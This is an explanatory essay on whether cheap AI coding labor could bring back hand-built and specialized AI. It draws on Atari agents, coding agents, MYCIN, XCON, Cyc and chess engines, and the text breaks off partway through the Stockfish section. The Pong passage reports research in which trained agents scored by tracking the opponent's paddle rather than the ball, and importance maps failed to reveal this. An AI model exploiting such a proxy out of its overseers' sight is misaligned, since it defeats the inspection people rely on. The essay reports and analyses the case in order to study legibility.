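# Whether cheap AI engineering labor would bring back hand-built and specialized AI systems

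## What it would mean for engineered AI to return

Artificial intelligence systems get some of their abilities from rules, formulas and program code that people write, and learn the rest from examples and practice. Until the 1980s, people wrote most of these abilities by hand, notably in expert systems, which applied a specialist's rules and facts about one field to new cases. Learned systems have since replaced hand-written ones in speech, vision, language and most games, and the systems that most people now call AI consist mainly of numbers that computers set during training.

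Cost explains a good part of that change. Skilled engineers stayed expensive while computation kept getting cheaper, so replacing engineering with computation saved money. But AI systems can now write software. If skilled engineering becomes cheap, will hand-built and specialized systems become competitive again? And would that make AI easier to understand and control, since a person can read a page of code but not a million learned numbers?

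The best-known reason to doubt that engineered AI will return is Sutton's (2019) argument in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which make use of growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Building knowledge in helps at first, but progress then stalls, and search and learning overtake it as computation gets cheaper. When Sutton wrote, that knowledge came from people, who had to spend their own time building it in. Much of the dispute is about whether his argument still holds if AI does that work instead.

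"Hand-built" and "specialized" are different properties. An explicit component is a part of an AI system that exists as code, rules or formulas rather than as learned numbers. A specialist system does one task or covers one domain, whether its builders wrote it or trained it. A tax calculator is both explicit and specialist, while a network trained to play a single video game is specialist but has almost no explicit components. A "return of engineered AI" could therefore mean more code, narrower systems, or both.

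### Two ways to return a ball

Breakout and Pong are paddle games. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up into a wall of bricks. In Pong, two players each try to get the ball past the other's paddle. In both games the player needs a policy, which is the rule or network that maps what the player observes (the screen) to what it does (move the paddle one way or the other).

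An engineer can write the Breakout policy with school geometry. If the ball is *h* rows above the paddle at horizontal position *x*, and moves *v* columns sideways and *w* rows down at each step, it reaches the paddle's level after *t* = *h*/*w* steps, at position *x* + *vt*. If that position lies beyond a side wall, the ball will have bounced, so the rule reflects the position back across the wall. For example, in a court 160 columns wide, a ball at column 130 and 60 rows up, moving 2 columns right and 3 rows down per step, arrives after 20 steps. The formula gives column 170, ten past the wall, so the paddle should go to column 150. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a Breakout program built around this calculation.

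The other engineer trains a neural network and writes nothing about balls. A neural network is a chain of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually sets negative totals to zero, and passes the totals to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output is good by some measure. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) took in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels. It output one number for each possible move, estimating the rewards that would follow. The layer sizes in the paper imply roughly 680,000 weights.

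These weights start out random, and so does the play. Improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The formula that hands out the reward is the reward function. Mnih and colleagues kept theirs crude: 1 when the score went up, −1 when it went down, 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximize the expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

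where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method compares two numbers for each recorded move. One is the network's estimate for that move. The other is the reward that actually followed, plus *γ* times the network's best estimate for the next situation. If the two disagree, the algorithm nudges all the weights to shrink the square of the gap. Early on every move is random, and over the first million frames the share of random moves falls to one in ten. Mnih and colleagues ran this for 10 million frames per game. Nobody told the network that there was a ball.

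### What each costs

The landing-point formula is quick to write, but it isn't enough to play well. An early version of Weng's program returned the ball reliably but stalled at 387 of a possible 864 points because the ball had settled into a loop that touched no bricks. The fix was a rule to aim a few pixels to one side after a long stretch without a reward. This raised the score to 507 and exposed a new problem with fast low balls. Rule-writing generally goes like this, and each round takes somebody who can watch a failure and work out its cause.

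Training takes machine time instead. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a standard network on 20 million frames of Pong in just under 11 hours, on a computer with one consumer graphics card. Mnih and colleagues used one network design with the same settings for seven games, and it beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. Someone writing rules would have to start again with each game, which made rules less economical than training.

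The landing-point rule, however, takes far less computation to run. It needs about a dozen arithmetic operations per decision, while the 2013 network, judging by its layer sizes, needs about three million multiplications. A modern chip can easily handle one such decision, but the computation adds up over many. Weng turned to rules because running a network in every routine software test was too expensive. But the dozen operations don't include finding the ball. Weng's program first read the ball's position from the console's memory and later found it on the screen by color. Searching by color works for a bright square on a black background but would not work well on photographs, and Weng cannot imagine code without a network solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photos.

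Both learned and hand-written players can fail when a game changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained on 17 Atari games on altered versions of those games, most of them easier. In one, a chicken has to cross a road where the cars have stopped. In another, the Pong opponent stands still after returning the ball. Across the whole set, every type of agent lost a significant part of its score, while people who had practiced the original games for 10 to 15 minutes adapted far better. More training on the altered game might repair a network, but it would take more machine time. The landing-point rule has no term for an opponent, so an opponent that stands still doesn't affect it. But the rule fails at once if gravity acts on the ball, because it assumes the ball travels in straight lines. Such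 sudden failure on cases the builders did not foresee is called brittleness, and written rules are notorious for it. An engineer can find and edit the line that contains the faulty assumption, though in a big program the edit may break something else.

That leaves inspection, for which Pong provides an unusually clear example. The computer opponent in Atari Pong is a small hand-written program that keeps its paddle level with the ball, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights. A network can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball, and their networks seem to have done so. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left the ball in view, scores fell to the level of random play. The usual inspection tool, an importance map that highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice,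 had not revealed this reliance on the opponent. The maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope.

The same researchers also built a player whose workings people could read. It turned the screen into a list of objects, computed distances and speeds with hand-written functions, and chose its moves with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about those quantities. The trained tree had the same fault, but the fault was now visible, because the tree contained a question about the distance between the two paddles where one would expect a question about the ball. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects, trained again, and got a player that could cope with an invisible opponent.

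(The suspicion was older. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports training networks against a hand-written opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached and otherwise moved at random. The baseline network never got above 15 points in 10,000 rounds of training. Its authors also tried an opponent that tracked the ball all the time, and they suspected that networks trained against that one were using its paddle as a clue.)

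People want engineered AI to be legible. Legibility is how well a person can understand a system in order to predict what it does and find its faults. The Pong tree is good evidence that legibility helps, but it also shows that the help is limited, since the readable player was no more correct than the unreadable one until somebody inspected it.

### A machine as the engineer

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the Breakout program with the landing-point rule after Weng gave it the job. Codex traced the stall at 387 points to the looping ball and added the sideways aim.

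A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. That text includes program code, so the model can write code as well as prose. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs, tests and revises software over many steps. Weng uses the term "heuristic learning" for improving a program in this way without training a new network.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure more formally in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* They give a coding agent the source code of a simulated task. Without human help, the agent reads the code to learn how each action changes the situation and what earns reward. It then writes a program that chooses actions, runs it, examines where it goes wrong and edits it. The version that does best in a 100-game check becomes the final policy. That program plays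 without a language model and sees only what a trained network would see.

The finished program is still cheap to run, but building and changing it now means paying for a coding agent's computation instead of an engineer's salary. The program may also be harder to inspect, because an agent can write more code in a day than anyone will read in a week. An engineer who wrote a rule by hand could explain it to a colleague, but with an agent's code there may be no person who ever knew why a given line is there.

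### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for a return of engineered AI tend to conflate three claims: that explicit systems have become affordable, that they have become better than learned ones, and that they are safer. Weng's essay, for example, lists explainability and sample efficiency together as advantages. But any of the three claims could be true while the others are false. A cheap program might play badly, and one that plays superbly might contain a million lines of code that nobody has read. A legible system might cost more than a network and still be worth the money to someone.

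Affordability is a claim about the whole bill. Weng holds that many hand-written rules were never too weak and were simply "too expensive to maintain", which coding agents change. That is plausible, but testing it takes prices: the agent's computation, the human supervision, and the upkeep over years, set against the cost of training and running a network. Most of the published comparisons count something else, namely environment steps, where one step is one action in a simulated task. By that measure the savings can be enormous. On a small puzzle in which the player must find a key and open a door, Zhang and colleagues report 1,789 steps for the coding agent and 400,000 for the better of two trained rivals. But a step in a simple simulator costs next to nothing, and hours of a frontier language model do not. Weng is open about this, and says that the comparison of steps leaves out the cost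 of the agent reading logs, writing code and watching videos. (On a physical robot, where each step takes real time and wears out real parts, saving steps would matter a good deal more.)

Head-to-head tests on the same task, with the same information, can show whether explicit systems are better than trained ones, and some now exist. Zhang and colleagues' programs beat standard networks in 15 of 16 simulated tasks. Those networks learned by trial and error alone, without a predictive model of the game. In a further set of tests, where both sides had only fixed recordings to work from, the programs clearly lost at simulated running and walking, with an average score of 59.9 against 80.6 for the best trained method. They did half as well as the best trained method at controlling a robot hand. The answer therefore depends on the task and on what the coding agent can read. In the first set of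 tests, the agent had the simulator's source code, which specifies exactly how the simulated world works. No such code exists for real settings such as a kitchen or a road.

The safety claim has the least direct evidence of the three, and establishing the other two would not establish it. It requires that people read the programs, that reading them lets people predict behavior and catch faults before they do harm, and that this still works as programs grow. In one of the policies from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for the battle game StarCraft, a unit retreats when the nearest enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 for a few steps after the unit's own last attack. A reader can tell from this rule what the unit will do at a distance of 2.5, which no one could tell from a network's weights. It is harder to tell why the threshold is 2.8 rather than 3.5, or what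 happens when dozens of such thresholds interact. A program's length is not much of a guide to its difficulty either. Weng points out that 80 lines in which every line affects every other may be "a time bomb", while 500 lines with clean divisions and good tests may be easy to maintain.

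## Expert systems from 1965 to 1995: what they cost and where they failed

Programmers in the 1960s had trouble with code in which every line affected every other. Some AI programmers dealt with this by separating knowledge about a subject from the code that reasoned with it, and by writing the knowledge as small, separate rules. This became the standard design of expert systems, with a general inference procedure to apply the rules.

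In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls DENDRAL the first expert system. It was a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In its earliest version, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code, and adding a new element meant editing that code. The programmers soon moved such facts into tables, where adding one was trivial. In *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of its later book on the work, the Stanford group says this experience led to its habit of separating knowledge from code and showed early on that putting the knowledge in was a bottleneck.

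### One rule at work

MYCIN, which the Stanford group built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. It had a store of patient facts, a set of rules, an inference procedure that chose which rules to try, and an explanation facility that showed the doctor which rules it had used. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reports 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

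One rule concerns a bacterium grown from a patient's sample. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and rod-shaped and grows in oxygen, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The expert who supplied the rule gave this conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 (the evidence rules the claim out) to 1 (the claim is certainly true).

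The facts have certainty factors too. Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape is likely (0.8), and growth in oxygen is less so (0.6). The inference procedure checks the three conditions in order and drops the rule if any of them is at 0.2 or below, a cutoff that the builders chose by trial. Here all three pass. The procedure then takes the lowest of the three numbers as its confidence in the conditions as a whole, and multiplies that by the strength of the rule:

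min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) = 0.6

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

MYCIN now stores "Enterobacteriaceae, 0.48" as a new fact. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN combines the two with the formula *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*), so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty. The result here is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

The inference procedure, not the doctor, chooses the rules. It starts from the question of whether any organism needs treatment and collects the rules whose conclusions bear on it. Each condition in those rules becomes a new question, for which the procedure collects further rules. When no rule can supply an answer, the program prompts the doctor for one. This method, called backward chaining, let the builders add a rule without specifying when the program should use it.

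It also made explanation easy. A doctor who answered a question by typing WHY saw, in English, the rule the program was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again brought up the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. In an example from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, a user asks why the program has ruled out streptococcus. The program shows the rule that could have identified it and the condition that failed, which was that the organism had to be round.

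However, MYCIN could explain its conclusions only by citing its rules. For example, it had a rule against giving tetracycline to children. The usual reason is that the drug stains growing teeth, but the program could apply the rule without including that reason. A reader who saw only the rule couldn't tell when an exception would be safe. Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's rules left out the models of disease and the strategy behind them, making the program harder to understand and modify.

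### Getting the rules out of the experts

Knowledge engineering is the work of getting knowledge out of experts and texts and writing it in a form a program can use. Edward Feigenbaum, a member of the DENDRAL team, helped popularize the term. Usually a specialist worked with a programmer, called the knowledge engineer, who knew very little about the subject at the start.

The engineer and the specialist began with interviews. The engineer had to learn enough of the specialist's vocabulary to ask sensible questions, and the two had to agree on what the program would reason about: organisms, cultures, sites of infection, drugs. *Knowledge Engineering* calls this the most difficult part of the job. Once they had a framework, they wrote rules fairly quickly and then turned to testing. The specialist told the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer made the changes and reran old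 cases to see whether anything had broken. If something had, they discussed it and started again. Otherwise, the specialist tried new cases until one went wrong, which started another round. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases produced no problems.

Codex went through much the same loop with its Breakout program. But Breakout's score immediately shows a coding agent whether an edit helped, whereas a specialist in infectious disease had to judge MYCIN's advice.

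The Stanford group thought this loop was one of the main reasons expert systems took so long to build, and tried to automate parts of it. They wrote programs that ran the library of test cases overnight and listed what had changed. They also wrote TEIRESIAS, which was meant to let a doctor correct the rules without an engineer, but the doctors who worked with the group never routinely used all of it. The group later wrote that it had underestimated the intellectual effort of building a good set of rules and how much an expert needed to know about the whole system.

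The slowness and cost of this work became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Feigenbaum treated it as a central problem for the field, as did *Building Expert Systems*, a 1983 handbook edited by Frederick Hayes-Roth, Donald Waterman and Douglas Lenat. The Stanford group first wrote much of its account of the interviews for that handbook.

Specialists could not simply write the rules down, partly because some of their knowledge had never been on paper. Buchanan argued in *Research on Expert Systems* that expertise, almost by definition, includes knowledge that nobody has codified in print. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung tests, used rules that came from work with one lung specialist and appeared in no medical textbook. Experts also talk to beginners in a simplified vocabulary, which is probably too coarse for solving hard cases. A doctor who has seen a thousand patients may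 recognize the next one's condition without going through any steps that could be reported.

The certainty factors showed this clearly, because doctors had to put a number on a hunch. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the group's book, reprints e-mails from February 1976 in which the team argues about them. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules, was giving weak clues strengths of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, so that several together could pass the 0.2 cutoff. Bill Clancey objected that nobody could reliably tell 0.05 from 0.1. He also thought that clues which looked reasonable one at a time might make no sense together, and that a doctor who saw the whole combination would stop and ask what was going on. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system, and added that specialists on the East Coast would probably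 disagree with Stanford's numbers.

Three years later Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the numbers mattered. They rounded every certainty factor in the rules to coarser scales and compared the results on ten meningitis cases. With only six values (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, it stayed the same in seven, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. So the experts' difficulty with exact numbers did less harm than the argument suggests. Part of the reason is that one antibiotic often works against many organisms. A program that had to name the single right organism would have had less room for error.

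### How good the advice was

The best evidence that hand-written rules could match specialists comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979). A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. The researchers gave the same written summary of each case to MYCIN, to five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, and to a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Each of the nine prescribed a treatment, and the researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received, for a total of ten prescriptions per case.

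Eight outside specialists then judged all the prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to what they would have prescribed, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
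|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

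MYCIN led the best faculty specialist by two ratings out of 80, which is too small a margin to call it better. It is safer to conclude that it did about as well as the specialists. It also prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the county hospital's doctors covered every infection, but in eight of the ten cases they used two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

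Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few. They were also members of the MYCIN project testing their own system, though the outside judges and hidden identities protect well against bias. A more important limit is that MYCIN worked from summaries, after a person had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided what was worth writing down.

MYCIN was never used to treat patients. Its developers planned to test it on hospital wards but didn't, and they stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book on the project. Each consultation required typing answers to about 50 questions, and the rules needed constant updating as new drugs and findings came in. Senator (2026) adds in *Implications for AI Research*, a retrospective on the expert systems boom, that diagnosis is only a small part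 of a doctor's job, so even a program that solved it wouldn't have helped doctors much.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Business was a more promising market. Digital Equipment Corporation assembled minicomputers to order, and a typical system had about 90 components. Someone had to check that the parts on each order were compatible and that none were missing. After failing to write ordinary programs for the job, Digital turned in 1978 to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who developed the expert system XCON (originally R1). Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON went into use in 1981, came to configure almost every computer Digital sold, and saved the company $25 million a year.

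After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987). That is about a dozen rules every working day. New products must account for a good deal of the change, since each one brings parts that the old rules don't cover. The paper reports that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder and harder to change. Digital responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it to make maintenance easier.

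Digital could afford this. At an illustrative cost of $100,000 per engineer per year, the reported saving would have paid for 250 engineers. XCON handled a huge number of similar orders, and a mistake in any of them was expensive. A firm with a few hundred cases a year would have needed much the same work to write and revise rules, with far less to gain.

The rules in a large system also turned out to be less independent than hoped. The MYCIN group had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others. But *Knowledge Engineering* reports that some experts needed to see similar rules before they could decide how strong a new one should be, and some needed to understand how the inference procedure would use it. The group's tools could detect two rules that drew opposite conclusions from the same conditions, or a rule that made another redundant. They could also count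 how often each rule applied, which revealed some rules that never succeeded and others that succeeded in cases where they shouldn't have.

Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Some of it went to companies that sold "shells", inference procedures without rules. Shells were not a viable business because customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge of their field, and supplying that knowledge was the major cost.

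By the late 1980s the market had collapsed. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes the collapse to the special computers that expert systems ran on, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop machines. That explains the fate of the computer makers better than that of expert systems, since shells moved to ordinary personal computers too. Senator gives more weight to the expense of building and maintaining the rules and to their poor performance on unusual cases. He also points out that rule processing survived as one of many features in database companies' products.

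### The cholera patient

John McCarthy made a different complaint in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). When he told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were up.

McCarthy calls such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually can't detect when a case is outside their scope. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but could not represent death or even illness. The program matched a treatment to the facts without predicting what would happen to the patient.

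Adding a rule to replace the lost fluid would deal with cholera, but somebody has to think of cholera first, and then of every other disease in which the infection is not the most urgent problem. In another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy argues that missing rules are only part of the difficulty. The patient is losing fluid while the antibiotic is killing the bacteria, and McCarthy knew of no convenient way to write down what people know about two things happening at once. He also doubted that if-then rules were the right form for everyday knowledge. For example, everyone knows that objects often make a noise when they collide. A person can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why the dog barked, but a rule usually captures only one of these uses.

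McCarthy grants that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. The program was built for blood infections and meningitis, and its users were doctors, who know that a cholera patient needs fluids. This is a reasonable defense of MYCIN unless the user trusts the program too much or there is no human user.

MYCIN was safer with a bacterium it had no record of. The bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease became known only after the program was finished, and if a doctor typed in its name, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response," which was unhelpful but harmless. The cholera bacterium was on its list, so MYCIN applied its rules and produced an answer. It is easy to program a check for whether an input is on a list, but much harder to program one for whether a familiar input has turned up in a situation the rules weren't written for. Programs written by coding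 agents face the same difficulty.

John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, gave another explanation for brittleness in his 1986 essay *Escaping Brittleness*. He argued that expert systems worked only within a narrow area and that even a slight shift in the domain required a lot of human intervention. He proposed letting programs revise their own rules. Many rules would compete to act, those that led to reward would gain strength, and the program would create new rules by recombining strong ones. This method depends more on a reward signal than on how much the rules' author knows. Holland was concerned that programs couldn't revise the knowledge they had, whereas McCarthy thought they lacked knowledge that people had not yet learned to express.

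### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, one of the editors of *Building Expert Systems*, began Cyc, the most ambitious attempt to supply the missing common sense. The plan was to write down everyday knowledge once, in a formal language, so that programs in many fields could use it.

According to IEEE Spectrum, Cyc had 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules by 2017, an average of about 2,000 new rules a day over 33 years. That is nearly 4,000 times as many rules as XCON had after seven years, though the two kinds of rule aren't really comparable. Lenat and his team were still adding to Cyc in 2021, when the magazine judged that it was "still nowhere near achieving general intelligence".

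A system could fall far short of general intelligence and still save a cholera patient, so a more useful test would compare expert systems with and without access to Cyc on cases that their builders hadn't foreseen. Still, Cyc is the closest thing to an experiment in what happens when people keep writing rules, and decades of it did not bring hand-built AI back. Cyc's supporters could say that the job needed still more rules. McCarthy's argument about noise and collisions suggests that the form of the rules was also a problem, in which case adding more rules of the same form would help less and less.

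### What cheaper labor would have changed

Expert systems failed for at least three reasons: rules were expensive to write, large sets of interacting rules were expensive to maintain, and nobody could state some of the knowledge the systems needed. Cheap engineering labor would affect each of these problems differently.

Cheap AI engineering labor helps most with writing the rules. The shell companies failed because their customers had to pay for the knowledge, and part of that cost was wages. But the MYCIN loop needed a specialist as well as an engineer. The engineer edited the rules and ran the old cases, while the specialist proposed changes, helped work out what had gone wrong, and tried new cases. Even if the engineer's work became free, the specialist, who was often the busier of the two, would still have to take part in every round. To remove that bottleneck, a machine would have to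 supply the medical knowledge as well as the programming. A language model could get some of that knowledge by reading, since Yu and colleagues say that the meningitis rules drew on journal articles and hundreds of hospital records as well as on specialists' experience.

The effect of cheap labor on maintenance is less certain. A set of 500 rules contains about 125,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but someone has to know which pairs do. Cheap labor could check far more pairs than Digital's engineers could, and could rerun every old case after every change. But it would also make rules easier to add, and each added rule is one more that later changes could interfere with. If the work per change keeps growing with the size of the system, as the experience with XCON suggests, lower wages would only delay the point at which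 maintenance becomes unaffordable. Reorganizing the rules, as Digital did with RIME, is meant to slow that growth. A coding agent could presumably do this too, and more often than a company could afford when people had to do it.

Hiring more engineers to interview experts doesn't help with knowledge that nobody can state. The alternative is to get the rules from records of what happened. In the 1970s, the DENDRAL team did this with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for interpreting chemical measurements from examples. King counts it among the first important machine-learning systems. Its results were still explicit rules that a chemist could read. But learning from records works only if the records already describe each case in suitable terms. A program can't learn to replace the fluid a patient has lost from hospital files that never mention how much was lost.

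## How cheap computation beat hand-built knowledge, 1990 to 2019

Other programs lost out in the same way as expert systems. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, based *The Bitter Lesson* on examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go researchers put enormous effort into knowledge that would let a program search less. About 20 years after the chess match, their programs lost out to ones that searched heavily and learned by playing against themselves. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, used about 7,500 times as much computing power as the 1997 chess machine.

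In the 1970s, the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and pick the most probable words. The statistical programs won. In vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, while modern networks learn what to look for.

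### Why knowledge would hold a method back

Sutton's main premise is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. If that cost halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. But researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computer, and when computing power is fixed, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program.

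That would explain why researchers keep building systems that get overtaken. Sutton also claims that building in knowledge does harm, because it takes time away from methods that use computation and researchers become attached to their approach. It also tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, and that vision networks still have a little built-in knowledge, such as the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

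The essay contains no measurements. Its four cases were chosen to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how often the pattern holds. They also don't establish why it held.

### Scarce labor or faulty knowledge

One explanation is that labor was scarce, while the computation that could replace it kept getting cheaper. Once a system covers the common cases, each further improvement requires handling many more rare ones. On this view, hand-written rules lost only because nobody could afford the labor to write enough of them.

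The other explanation is that the hand-built knowledge was incomplete or wrong. If experts misjudge what matters, more engineers will just encode the same misjudgments in more detail.

Sutton's essay supports both readings. His premise that computation keeps getting cheaper fits the labor explanation. But he says that researchers built their systems to work the way they thought their own minds worked, and that minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which suggests that the knowledge they built in was too simple.

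Cheap engineering labor removes only the first obstacle. It would not by itself correct a mistaken idea that every expert shares.

Chess is useful for comparing the two explanations because chess programs, usually called engines, have two distinct parts and a common scale of strength. Search works through possible moves and replies, and evaluation scores the position at the end of each line of moves. Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions that score +3 and −1, and move B allows two that lead to +1 and +0.5. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine, so A is worth −1, B is worth +0.5, and the engine plays B. If the engine examines B first, it can drop A as soon as it finds the −1, without examining A's other replies, a shortcut called alpha-beta search. The work still grows quickly with depth. With ten possible moves per turn and no shortcuts, looking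 four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million.

The scale of strength is the Elo rating. If one player is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 250 means 81%.

### Deep Blue was full of hand-written chess knowledge

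IBM's Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, had 480 special-purpose chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). So far this fits Sutton's account.

But its evaluation recognized about 8,000 features of a position, and the team had created and tuned most of them by hand. For rooks, the chip checked whether each column of the board held an enemy pawn, what else blocked the way, whether the machine's own pawn was there, how many rooks could use the column, and how close it was to the center. These factors made 192 combinations, each with its own value. In slides shown at Hot Chips, a processor conference, the designers called chip speed "secondary" and set the goal of including every evaluation term from chess books.

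Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Between the matches, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they thought the search was already good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation. By their rule of thumb, ten times the speed was worth 200 Elo points, so doubling the speed was worth about 60. Two six-game matches are too few to show how much the new evaluation added. Still, Deep Blue used a great deal of chess knowledge as well as computation, so its win was hardly a victory of computation over knowledge.

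Deep Blue's evaluation function provides some evidence for both the knowledge explanation and the labor explanation. When the team used an automatic method to check the hand-set values for the pawns that shelter the king, it found that the values were systematically too low. The experts had chosen the right concept but misjudged its value, as the knowledge explanation would predict. However, Campbell and colleagues say that tuning was "far from complete", and with 8,000 features to tune, that was a shortage of labor.

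### How much computation explains

Thompson and colleagues found that among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in the programs' strength.

This supports Sutton less strongly than it seems to. Programs also improved over those six decades, so a correlation with computing power overstates how much of the progress came from better computers. Thompson and colleagues assume that the amount of labor changed little by comparison, but the example they give is the staff of a US weather agency.

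A cleaner test would run a modern hand-written program on an old computer. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 essay, simulates this with Stockfish 8, a version of a free, volunteer-developed chess engine that still had a hand-written evaluation. By limiting how many positions the engine could search, the essay estimates that it would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Better software was worth at most 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

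(The comparison with Kasparov is rough. As *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out, a rating earned against engines isn't directly comparable to one earned against people. But at 242 points per tenfold increase, even an error of 200 points would amount to less than a factor of ten.)

Hand-written chess programs in 1997 were therefore far from their limit, and further work improved them greatly, which favors the labor explanation. But the gain came from both search and evaluation, and the simulation can't separate the two. Labor also wasn't the only cause. Stockfish's volunteers test each proposed change by having the old and new versions play thousands of games, so much of the improvement in this hand-written engine depended on computation that earlier programmers didn't have.

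### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

On August 6, 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could do the evaluation instead, and kept the alpha-beta search. The network had been trained on millions of positions scored by moderately deep searches, so it could estimate the result of such a search without running one. It also needed little computation, since a move changes only a few of its inputs and the engine can reuse most of the previous calculation.

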